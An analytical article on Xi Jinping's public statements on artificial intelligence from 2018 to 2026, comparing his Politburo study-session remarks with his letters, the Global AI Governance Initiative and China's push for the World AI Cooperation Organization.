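# Xi Jinping's public statements on artificial intelligence, 2018–2025

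## How Xi Jinping speaks on AI, and what the two Politburo study sessions said

Xi Jinping, who has led China since 2012, spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) in letters, speeches and meetings with foreign leaders between 2018 and 2025. Three of those statements reached audiences well outside the Communist Party: a letter to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in September 2018, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and an agreement with US President Joe Biden in November 2024 on human control over nuclear weapons. Xi also spoke about AI at two study sessions of the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so top leaders, in October 2018 and April 2025. Because he was instructing the people who run the country, the sessions are a useful comparison for what he told everyone else.

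Xi is general secretary of the party, president of the state and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. State media list the three offices in that order at big domestic occasions, as in state broadcaster CCTV's digest of his month, *天天学习丨中南海月刊（2026.07）* (2026). The office he uses varies with the audience. He addresses the Politburo as general secretary, but he signed his July 2026 keynote to the World AI Conference, *学习时间丨习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (Xi, 2026), as state president only.

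Chinese officials treat Xi's remarks on AI as direction for policy and repeat his wording. In autumn 2018 the computer scientist Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the national legislature. He began with Xi's letter of that September and credited Xi with "pointing out the direction" (Tan 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). Ministries do the same. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, the industry ministry's 2021 guidelines on blockchain quoted what Xi had told a study session two years earlier.

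The wording also reaches lower levels of the party as required reading. After the April 2025 session, Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) put the official summary on its compulsory reading list for staff and students. The optional items included *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Gao Wen, the scientist who had lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018. Gao presented it as a study of Xi's "important expositions" on the subject. Even the party committee of a provincial drug regulator reprinted the summary in a study pack for its members, Fujian Medical Products Administration's *理论学习参考* (2025). These materials show that the text circulated, but they don't show whether anyone acted on it.

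### Four forms of statement

Xi's words on AI reach the public in four forms, some much closer than others to anything he wrote or said himself.

When Xi sends a congratulatory letter to an event, another official usually reads it out at the opening, and state media then publish it under Xi's name. The letter is nominally for the guests, though Tan's lecture shows how quickly officials in China take up its message. Staff presumably draft the letters, but the wording is officially Xi's own. Each letter is only a few sentences of greeting, so it has little room for detail.

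A speech published in full is better evidence because it is in the first person, carries Xi's name, and is long enough to contain an argument. His speechwriters' share in it is unknown. Some speeches are published later than he gives them. The party journal *Qiushi* printed Xi (2025), *朝着建成科技强国的宏伟目标奋勇前进*, nine months after he delivered it at a national science conference in June 2024. The party also decides what a "full text" includes. Xinhua's *《习近平党建文选》第一卷、第二卷主要篇目介绍* (2026), a guide to a new collection of Xi's works on party building, lists several study-session speeches that the collection prints only in part.

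A readout is a government's own account of a meeting between leaders, written by officials in the third person for the public at home and for other governments. The other side need not agree with any of it. Beijing and Washington each issued one after Xi met Biden in November 2024. A Chinese readout is good evidence of the position Beijing wanted on record, but weaker evidence of what Xi said in the meeting. When both governments report the same commitment, the evidence that it was made is much stronger.

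Only official summaries by Xinhua, the state news agency, are available for the Politburo's 2018 and 2025 study sessions on AI. They were the most extensive public accounts of the sessions, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialist comments from a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy. Xinhua writes for officials and party members. It paraphrases Xi ("Xi pointed out", "Xi stressed") without quotation marks and omits what the invited expert said.

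A fair amount of the summary's wording is probably Xi's own. In the 2025 summary, Xi called for systems of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and the same string of Chinese words recurs in his July 2026 keynote. Xinhua seems to keep his set phrases, although his speechwriters may instead have taken this one from the summary. Outsiders cannot tell what Xinhua leaves out.

### What a study session is for

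A Politburo study session is a meeting of about two hours at which an expert lectures and then Xi gives instructions. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, started the practice after becoming party leader in 2002. Under Xi the Politburo has held one roughly every six weeks, according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), an annotated translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

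Study sessions are mostly planned in advance. Party staff choose the expert and work on the lecture with him. One professor who lectured in 2013 said he prepared for more than three months, and ChinaTalk reports as many as three rehearsals. The scholar Yiyi Lu wrote in 2007 that the sessions' purposes included sending signals to lower officials and building consensus at the top. An instruction from a study session therefore usually states a view that the leadership has already settled on and wants everyone to follow, and seldom introduces new policy.

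### The word *anquan*

The standard Chinese official phrase for acceptable AI is *anquan kekong*, "secure and controllable". At the study sessions, Xi used a longer version, "secure, reliable and controllable". *Anquan* means both safety and security, so translators have to guess from context which is meant. In English, "AI safety" suggests preventing accidents or systems that escape control, while "security" suggests protection against attackers, or the security of the state.

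Translators differ on whether to render *anquan* as "safety" or "security". DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) has Xi asking for AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable". In 2025 Xi used the same three Chinese words, but CSET translated the first as "safety". Anyone comparing the two English texts could wrongly conclude that Xi had moved from security to safety. Official Chinese translations are no more consistent. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has "safety" in its English title and "security" in its first principle. In one paragraph of the 2026 keynote, Xi used *anquan* both for AI that stays under human control and for the "national security" that he accused unnamed countries of stretching too far.

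Researchers disagree about what *anquan* covers in practice. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the researcher Alex Colville examined standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. The standards require developers to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, refreshed monthly. They list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top. Colville concluded that Western researchers who see China converging on their own idea of AI safety are reading too much into the word *anquan*. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) likewise found that the standards for generative AI reflect worry about content the party objects to.

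Besides political content, version 2.0 of the TC260 framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control over AI and misuse of openly released models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported. When Xi says *anquan* without elaborating, he may be referring to any of these concerns.

In 2025 Xi called for AI hardware and software that are *zizhu kekong*, which CSET translates as "autonomously controllable". DigiChina's editor explains the term as freedom from troublesome foreign dependence or interference. It does not refer to whether people can control an AI system's behavior.

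### The session of 31 October 2018

The first Politburo session on AI came a little over a year after the government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set goals up to 2030. Gao Wen, then a professor at Peking University, gave the lecture. State media reported the session in much less detail in English than in Chinese, so DigiChina's translation of the Chinese summary is the better English source.

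Xi called AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, meaning that progress in AI pulls other fields along. He described developing AI faster as a "strategic handhold" for taking the initiative in the global competition between states over science and technology.

When Xi discussed dependence on foreign technology, he told the Politburo to pay attention to China's shortcomings and keep critical and core AI technologies "in our own hands", without naming any country or product. He wanted to do this through original research. He wanted scientists to go into the "no man's land" at the frontier and China to be in the front rank in AI theory.

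Most of the summary is about how China should use AI. China's economy was moving from fast growth to what Xi called high-quality growth, and it needed new sources of productivity. Xi wanted companies to use China's two advantages, its huge quantities of data and its huge home market, to bring AI into every industry. He also wanted AI used in public services (schools, medicine, housing, transport, care for elderly and disabled people) and in government, where he asked for smart cities, better prediction of what the public needs, and "deep application" of AI in public security.

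Xi raised risk near the end, in two sentences of a long paragraph otherwise about those services. He asked for analysis and prevention of "potential risks" but gave no examples. He also asked for protection of the people's interests and national security, for AI that is secure, reliable and controllable, and for research on legal and ethical questions that would lead to laws.

### The session of 25 April 2025

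The Politburo held its second study session on AI in April 2025, six and a half years after the first. By then the United States and its allies had restricted sales of advanced chips to China for more than two years, and the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had surprised the industry with the models it released in December 2024 and January 2025. ChinaTalk suggests DeepSeek as the obvious reason for the timing, since preparations that began in January would have led to a session in April. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, a specialist in computer vision, gave the lecture.

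The most complete English version is CSIS's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调 坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展*, which the Washington think tank presents with the Chinese and English side by side. Unlike CSET's translation, it includes the sentence in which Xi, after praising a leap in China's overall strength in AI, admitted that there were still "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and key core technologies.

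Xi called for self-reliance, telling the Politburo to concentrate efforts on high-end chips and basic software, and to build a system of AI hardware and software free of foreign control. The state was to use what he called the new national system, mobilising the whole country's resources behind a goal, though companies were to lead in turning research into products. The tools he listed were intellectual property rules, taxes, government purchasing, access to facilities, and AI education at every stage of schooling. He also asked for coordinated construction of computing infrastructure and more sharing of data. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's forum, took the passage on chips as a direct reply to American policy. That seems right, although Xi did not mention the United States.

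Xi then said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and "unprecedented risks and challenges". He asked officials to speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards, and to build systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

Specialists disagreed about how significant this passage was. In the same forum, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns up to then. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed, and noted that Xi mentioned neither large language models nor artificial general intelligence. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, took a middle position. They said that Chinese leaders had never before described the risks of AI as unprecedented, but that Xi had not specified which risks he meant. The text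 best supports their reading. The language is stronger and the measures are more concrete than before, but the summary does not show whether Xi was thinking of runaway systems, political content, unemployment or all of them.

In the last paragraph, which concerns other countries, Xi said that AI can be an "international public good". He asked for help with capacity-building in the Global South, meaning the training, equipment and technical support that let poorer countries develop and use AI. He also wanted a global governance framework and common standards soon. Singer thought "public good" echoed a 2024 statement by an international group of scientists concerned with AI safety. ChinaTalk doubted that the meaning was the same, and its reading fits the passage better. The scientists had called *safety* a public good, because everyone gains when someone prevents a disaster, while Xi applied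 the term to AI itself when discussing the spread of the technology.

*二十届中央政治局集体学习*, a list of Politburo study sessions on the party newspaper's website, People's Daily Online, runs to April 2026 and includes no later session on AI. The list may be incomplete, because it has no entry for the thirteenth session, in spring 2024. Xi has touched on AI at sessions about other subjects. At a session on defence in July 2026, he asked for more military use of unmanned intelligent technology, according to Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026).

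### What changed between 2018 and 2025

- Self-reliance and practical application moved into the headline of the summary. In 2018 the headline was simply the "healthy development" of AI.
- Xi's general worry about core technologies became a worry about two things in particular, high-end chips and basic software.
- Risk got a paragraph of its own, and "potential" risks became "unprecedented" ones. The secure, reliable and controllable formula stayed as it was, but the mention of national security beside it disappeared.
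- International cooperation, absent in 2018, took up the whole closing paragraph.
- The 2018 passages on schools, hospitals, smart cities and public security have no counterpart in 2025, when Xi spoke of applications almost entirely in terms of industry and science.

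## The letter to the 2018 World AI Conference and later messages within China

The first World AI Conference (WAIC) opened in Shanghai on 17 September 2018. Four national ministries and agencies organised it with the city government and the national academies of science and engineering. Guests came from nearly 40 countries and regions, and more than 200 leading AI companies took part. Xi did not attend but sent a congratulatory letter. Li Qiang, then Shanghai's party secretary and now China's prime minister, read it out at the opening ceremony.

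### The letter of 17 September 2018

Most of the letter is available in English in the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018). Xi wrote that a new generation of AI was booming worldwide, giving economies new energy and changing how people work and live. He said it also raised new issues in law, security, employment, ethics and "government governance". To seize the opportunity and deal with these issues, he wrote, countries had to cooperate more deeply and explore the questions together. He said China was willing to work with other countries to develop AI, protect security and share the results.

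Xi then wrote that China was pursuing high-quality development and that AI would make its economy and society more intelligent and improve public services and city management. He offered other countries cooperation on technology, data sharing and markets for applications, so that they could share the opportunities of the digital economy. He closed by asking the guests to exchange ideas and make AI benefit humanity.

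In the letter, Xi mentioned the five issues only as a reason for countries to cooperate. He did not say how serious any of them was or propose a rule, treaty or organisation to deal with them.

Xinhua's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018) gives the fifth issue as *zhengfu zhili*, which refers to how governments govern. The agency's English report, *China willing to share opportunities in digital economy* (Xinhua, 2018), shortens this to "governance", which a reader could take to mean rules for AI. Xi was probably thinking of how AI would affect the work of the state.

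Some of the letter used standard wording. On the same day, Xi wrote to a conference in Beijing on public science literacy. According to Xinhua, he also described a technological revolution in that letter that was "profoundly changing" how humanity produces and lives, called for open cooperation between countries, spoke of sharing the results of development and asked the guests to exchange ideas. But he gave the science conference no list of problems, so the five issues are the part of the WAIC letter written with AI in mind.

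### How officials used the letter

After reading the letter aloud, Li Qiang told the audience that Xi had pointed out the direction for the "rapid and healthy development" of AI. He said Shanghai should become a source of new ideas, a showcase for applications, a supplier of systems and a place where talent gathers. The next morning he met financiers who had come for the conference's investment forum. According to Xinmin Evening News (2018), he told them that Shanghai had to carry out the spirit of Xi's letter by building a "high ground" for AI, and he invited them to invest more in the city. Within a day, local officials were treating Xi's greeting to international guests as an instruction to the city government and using it to attract investment.

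Vice Premier Liu He also spoke at the opening. He took Xi's letter as proof that the leadership cared about AI, then raised matters that Xi had left out. He said China had started with demand-driven business models and now had to strengthen basic research, infrastructure and training. *Nation aims to boost AI to benefit world* (He, 2018) quotes Liu's promise to encourage "zero to one" original research, meaning work that creates something new. Liu also promised stronger protection of intellectual property and better conditions for private and small companies. On ethics and law, he stayed close to the letter and called for countries to work together on both. Xi also stressed original research when he spoke to the Politburo six weeks later, which suggests that the leadership had largely settled its policy before that study session.

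The Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao collected reactions to the letter from local business people and academics, who each related it to their own field. Wang Tao, head of the online medical company Ping An Good Doctor, said that it gave direction to companies developing AI in health care. Of those quoted, only Liu Xianquan, a law professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, discussed the risks. He expected AI to pose severe challenges to politics, the economy and society, and wanted legislators to regulate those responsible before problems arose.

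In a lecture to the national legislature that autumn, Tan Tieniu quoted only Xi's sentence about a more intelligent economy, public services and city management. He left out the appeal for international cooperation and then described AI as a "new high ground in strategic competition" between countries. Tan also discussed risks, including bias and threats to privacy, and said that driverless vehicles raised questions about traffic rules. But he listed the idea that robots will rule the world within 30 years among the public's misconceptions.

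### What the Politburo heard and the conference did not

Xi told both audiences that AI was changing the economy, would help China achieve high-quality development, and would improve public services and cities. He also raised security, law and ethics with both.

However, Xi offered other countries cooperation on data sharing and application markets in the letter, while at the study session he treated both, in DigiChina's translation, as national advantages for China to exploit. Both statements can be sincere, since a country can trade on its strengths. But a foreign guest in Shanghai would not have learned from the letter that Xi saw data and markets as assets in a competition.

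The letter omits the competition itself, the demand that China keep core technologies in its own hands, and the use of AI in public security. In the letter, Xi wrote of countries protecting security jointly, whereas at the session he asked officials to safeguard national security and to make AI secure, reliable and controllable.

In the letter, Xi mentioned employment to a foreign audience, while the summary of the study session mentions only "potential risks" and "social issues". Employment was probably included because it belonged on any list of AI issues at an international conference. Its inclusion does not show that Xi was worried about jobs in 2018. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan finds that Chinese concern about mass displacement of workers by AI is recent and asks why the country's leaders were not worried earlier.

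### Two letters to Chongqing

Xi has also written to technology expos in the southwestern city of Chongqing, and two of these letters, sent seven years apart, show how his message on AI changed. The first went to the Smart China Expo, which opened on 23 August 2018, less than a month before WAIC. According to Xinhua's *Xi sends congratulatory letter to Smart China Expo* (2018), he mentioned AI once, after the internet and big data, as an example of fast-changing information technology. He focused on the digital economy, which he wanted China to turn into new industries and use to modernise existing ones. He offered international cooperation but mentioned no risks or rules.

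The second letter went to the World Smart Industry Expo on 5 September 2025. Xinhua's *Xi sends congratulatory letter to World Smart Industry Expo 2025* (2025) shows that this time Xi wrote about AI from the first sentence. He paired the "development and governance" of AI and said that China was ready to coordinate with other countries on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. He wrote that AI should be an "international public good" that benefits humanity. He named no risks in this letter either, whereas the WAIC letter had raised five issues.

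Parts of the 2025 letter came from existing texts. Xinhua's summary of that April's study session contains, almost word for word, the letter's phrases about deeply integrating AI innovation with industrial innovation and about AI profoundly changing how people produce and live. Other parts reappeared later. On 1 November 2025, Xi told Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that China hoped to provide "AI public goods" through cooperation on strategies, rules and standards, according to the text published by Xinhua. It was to do so through the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China had proposed that year.

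The meaning of "public good" shifted over time. Economists use the term for things like street lighting, which nobody can be kept from using and which one person's use does not diminish. Commercial AI services do not fit that definition. The Chinese term, *gonggong chanpin*, literally means "public product", and by November Xi was using it for something that China would supply. The letter to Chongqing is best read the same way, as a promise of access to AI with China as one of the providers.

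Xi's other messages to audiences in China were mostly about growth and national strength. In June 2024 he wrote to the World Intelligence Expo about technology's "profound impact on global economic and social development", as quoted in The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024). In his televised address on New Year's Eve 2025, he celebrated breakthroughs in large AI models and in the domestic chips that run them, according to MLex's *Xi highlights AI, domestic chips as China maps next phase of growth* (2026).

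### Does Xi fear catastrophic risk?

The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (August 2024) raised the possibility that Xi had come to share the fears of "doomers", people who believe unchecked AI threatens humanity's existence. As evidence, the article noted that Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, had warned Xi about catastrophic AI risks in Beijing in July 2023, and that several leading Chinese scientists with access to the party held similar views. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, said in July 2024 that AI was a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons.

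The article's more direct evidence came from a letter from Xi to Yao, a decision by the party's Central Committee and a study guide for officials. Some of these are much stronger evidence than others.

The letter to Yao is the weakest evidence, because it shows that Xi respects Yao but not that he shares Yao's fears about AI. Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024) reports that Xi was answering a letter in which Yao had looked back on twenty years of teaching and research in China. Xi praised his dedication and asked him to train more innovative talent and help China become self-reliant in science and technology. The Economist described the letter as praise for Yao's work on AI, but Xinhua's account mentions AI only in the name of the college that Yao heads.

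The Central Committee's decision from the Third Plenum of July 2024, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years, is much better evidence. It called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) concluded from the placement of this sentence that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind. The sentence appears in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, while the party's worries about AI-generated content appear in a different section.

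Official commentaries did not make clear which threats those were. One explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. An article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* came closer to the doomers' concerns and called for research to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. The decision is also the work of a whole committee, which Xi leads. He must have approved the text, but the sentence on AI is one item in a very long list.

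The study guide contains the strongest language. According to The Economist, it told officials to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety" and said AI would determine the fate of all mankind. If Xi wrote that, it would go well beyond anything in his letters. But the article says only that he "is said to have" edited the guide himself, and gives no source.

The Economist also reported that AI risk had become a subject of study sessions for party leaders in 2024. The Politburo held no sessions devoted to AI that year, so The Economist must have meant other study sessions.

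Advisers' opinions are uncertain evidence of Xi's own. Gao Wen, who lectured at the 2018 session, co-wrote a paper published in 2021 arguing that an AI able to improve itself would by default lead to catastrophe. Because it appeared three years after the session, it is weak evidence of what he told the Politburo. Sheehan reports that at the 2024 WAIC, Gao described human-level AI as a distant possibility, while Yao called for research to shift urgently towards safety.

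Most of the texts up to 2025 fit the view that Xi's words were routine. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, wrote in DigiChina's July 2026 forum that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks on AI, or get "a dutiful nod" alongside other governance topics. That describes the 2018 letter well. Whole phrases also recur across the texts, which suggests that drafters assembled the letters from approved language, so a single word in one of them is weak evidence of what Xi thought.

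That explanation is less convincing for 2026. In late January Xi told officials from across the country that China must not let AI "spiral out of control", according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). Xinhua's summary of his 30 January speech to the Politburo on the industries of the future contains only a general call to guard against "related risks". Months later the party journal *Qiushi* printed the speech itself, in which Xi asked officials to prepare for technology running out of control, breakdowns in ethics and the misuse of data. In July he told WAIC in person that governments needed measures to "forestall loss of control" (*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi, 2026).

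Xinhua's summary reduced the most alarming words in the *Qiushi* text of Xi's remarks to a stock phrase. He may have said similar things at the 2018 and 2025 sessions, for which only summaries exist. That those summaries don't mention loss of control is therefore weak evidence that he was unconcerned.

Even in his 2026 remarks, Xi did not go as far as doomers do. In the speech to the Politburo, he placed the warning under the last of five tasks, after long passages on support for companies, finance and talent, and he did not explain what losing control would involve. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina forum, thought it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. She noted that an essay in the party's main theory journal used "human control" more broadly,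 to include preserving human judgment and power.

Lu also attributed the stronger language to Chinese models having caught up. She argued that officials saw the dangers of the most advanced systems as remote while Chinese models lagged, but now that the models are near the frontier, Beijing needs to address those dangers if it wants to lead internationally. The timing fits her explanation. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes how DeepSeek's success in early 2025 gave the leadership new confidence, and how promises of better AI laws followed. But more capable models give Xi reason for both real concern and diplomacy, so the timing doesn't show which is behind the stronger language.

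There is little sign that Xi would slow China's AI development because of any fears he has about the technology. In 2024 the science minister, Yin Hejun, used an old party slogan to argue that development, including in AI, was China's greatest source of security. *Technological trade-offs* (2026) quotes a government adviser in Beijing who said that the party, if forced to choose, would put its technological goals first, because it regards winning the AI race as a matter of "life or death".

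## The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023

In October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which contains eleven proposals for how governments and developers should handle AI. In his 2018 letter to the World AI Conference, he had listed problems that AI raised but proposed no rules.

### What Xi said and what officials published

Xi announced the initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of countries that take part in China's programme of overseas infrastructure and trade. His opening speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (Xi, 2023), listed eight steps that China would take. AI came under the fifth, on science and technology, after plans for joint laboratories and visits by young scientists. In two sentences, he said that China would put forward an initiative on AI governance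 at the forum and was ready to work with other countries for "sound, orderly and secure" development of AI. He did not describe the initiative's contents.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released the text of the initiative, according to Digital Watch's *China launches global AI governance initiative*. The foreign ministry posted the full English version two days after Xi's speech, as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). On 23 October, China's ambassador to the United Nations sent it to the Secretary-General and asked him to circulate it as a General Assembly document (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). Circulation put the text on record at the UN without requiring any other country to vote on it or agree to it.

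The Initiative's text names no author. Xi has since treated it as his own, and in July 2026 he spoke of what China had done "since I proposed" it. The text is good evidence of Chinese policy but weaker evidence of Xi's own thinking. Its words on human control, for example, do not appear in his speech.

### What the proposals ask for

The introduction repeats some language from texts for Chinese readers. The initiative calls for AI to be "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". Xi used the first three terms with the Politburo in 2018, and the fourth is an addition for readers abroad. The initiative also calls on countries to put equal emphasis on development and security, a principle that China's regulator had written into its rules on generative AI in July 2023.

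The Initiative's safety clauses are mostly for developers, who should make AI easier to explain and predict, use more accurate data, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Other people should be able to review, monitor and trace what developers build. Developers should also avoid discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender, from data collection to the finished product. An engineer could work on all of these goals, but the Initiative does not define them. Human control, for example, could mean that a person approves each decision, or only that someone can switch the system off.

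The Global AI Governance Initiative calls on governments to set up testing and assessment based on levels of risk, pass laws to protect privacy and personal data, and create a system of ethical review. It does not specify how many risk levels there should be or what test result should stop a company from releasing a model. China was already regulating generative AI, so it had little new to do under these clauses.

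The only concrete duty in the proposal on sovereignty is that anyone who supplies AI to another country must obey that country's laws. The proposal also opposes using AI to spread disinformation or to interfere in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". Many governments share the concern about disinformation, but "social order" is broad enough for a government to object to a foreign chatbot that criticises how it rules. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, raises the opposite concern, that a Chinese language model might censor material on the right to protest wherever people use it.

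Another proposal is that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The text does not name the United States, but in practice this is a request that Washington drop its export controls. The proposal also calls for sharing AI knowledge and releasing the technology on open-source terms, which would apply to Chinese and American companies alike.

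The Initiative addresses military AI in one sentence, which says that all countries, "especially major countries", should take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to it. This does not rule out any weapon. The Initiative requires human control in a different proposal, as a duty of developers, so it does not require a person to decide on the use of force. It also does not mention nuclear weapons, on which Xi and Biden reached a much more specific agreement 13 months later.

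The last proposal is to give developing countries a greater say in AI governance and help them close the gap with richer countries, though it specifies no amounts of money. It also supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on setting up an international institution to govern AI, but does not propose creating one.

The remaining clauses state principles, including that AI should be people-centred, serve good ends and respect humanity's common values, among which the Initiative counts democracy and freedom. Nobody could check whether a government had complied with these. The principle that countries should make decisions by consensus has more practical effect, because it would let any participant, including China, block a rule it disliked.

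On the day of the speech, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson listed the initiative's "core components" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). These included the opposition to exclusive groups, testing by level of risk, the UN institution and help for developing countries, but not human control or military AI.

### Chip controls and the Bletchley summit

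The United States had tightened its export controls the day before Xi's speech. International Business Times reported that the new rules restricted China's access to Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to comply with earlier limits. Two weeks after the speech, Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. China had already been invited to at least part of the summit when it published the initiative, and it later attended and signed the declaration. At the time, the European Union was finishing its AI Act, and the UN Secretary-General was setting up an advisory body on AI.

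The initiative's drafters more likely had American chip controls as a whole in mind than the new rules issued a day earlier. One day is very little time to draft and clear an eleven-point text, and the first broad American controls on AI chips were already a year old. Xi told the forum that China opposed "unilateral sanctions, economic coercion and decoupling", but he said this about trade in general, well before he came to AI.

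The date of the Bletchley summit had been public for weeks, so China probably wanted to put its own position on record first. Britain had called the summit to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models, while Xi was speaking to governments that mostly had no such models and wanted access to them.

### Diplomacy or a safety policy?

Most analysts read the initiative and China's later proposals as a bid for influence. Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, argues that China used to spread its approach by exporting equipment and technical standards, and now also wants to rewrite international norms to favour state control. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) is more concerned with markets. It predicts that the spread of Chinese rules will make it easier for Chinese companies to export their models and more expensive for American firms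 to compete. Digital Watch saw an attempt to strengthen China's leadership among developing countries.

The safety clauses may also reflect more than a wish to embarrass Washington, since their demands for human control, traceability and risk testing apply to Chinese developers too. Sheehan's reading of the party's 2024 plenum decision as concerned with large-scale threats to the public supports this view. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the think tank CEIAS, cites studies which found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones. She argues that AI would become safer worldwide if China's new organisation, which followed the initiative, encouraged stricter testing. This is a hope for the organisation and does not show what China's motives were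 in 2023.

China's later actions fit the diplomatic reading better. In July 2026 Xi listed the steps that had followed from the initiative: a UN resolution and an action plan on capacity-building, a programme of international cooperation on applying AI, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). None of these is mainly about testing or controlling models. China has pursued those aims at home, for instance in the national framework that now covers loss of control. China may well be sincere about the safety clauses, but it has put its diplomatic effort into the other clauses.

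### From the UN resolution to WAICO

The General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus in 2024. This is the initiative's clearest success, though such resolutions do not bind governments. Basu says the resolution links AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty, two themes of the 2023 text. China and Zambia also co-chair a "Group of Friends" of eighty countries and UN bodies that holds seminars on AI capacity-building.

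The UN itself has moved more towards discussing AI than governing it. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) points out that neither can lead to binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that Prime Minister Li Qiang announced China's plan for the body, WAICO, in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. He also presented a thirteen-point action plan that called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. Xi himself took up the WAICO proposal that November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' summit in South Korea.

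On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His support helps China answer the charge that it is building a rival to the UN. But WAICO is legally independent of the UN, whereas the 2023 text referred to an institution within the UN framework. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, told CEIAS that China uses the language of multilateralism to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership.

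### Who has joined WAICO, and what it can do

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 countries that had signed by the end of the summer:

- **Asia, including Russia (16):** Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam.
- **Africa (13):** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Zambia.
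- **Latin America and the Caribbean (5):** Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua and Venezuela.
- **Europe (3):** Belarus, Georgia and Serbia.

By early November, 38 countries had joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as founding members, according to the technology site IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026), a report on a press conference by China's planning commission. SESEC's list includes no member of the G7 or the European Union. India and Thailand are also absent, although Thailand's prime minister spoke at the conference in Shanghai. Two months before the signing, Basu had written that developing countries were not backing the institutions China proposed. The signatures have made that judgment outdated, although signing commits a government to very little.

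The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the 38 to do so and that preparations for full operation were still under way. Magliveras thinks the threshold is risky because, although it lets WAICO start early, the organisation could begin as an arrangement among a handful of states if few others ratify.

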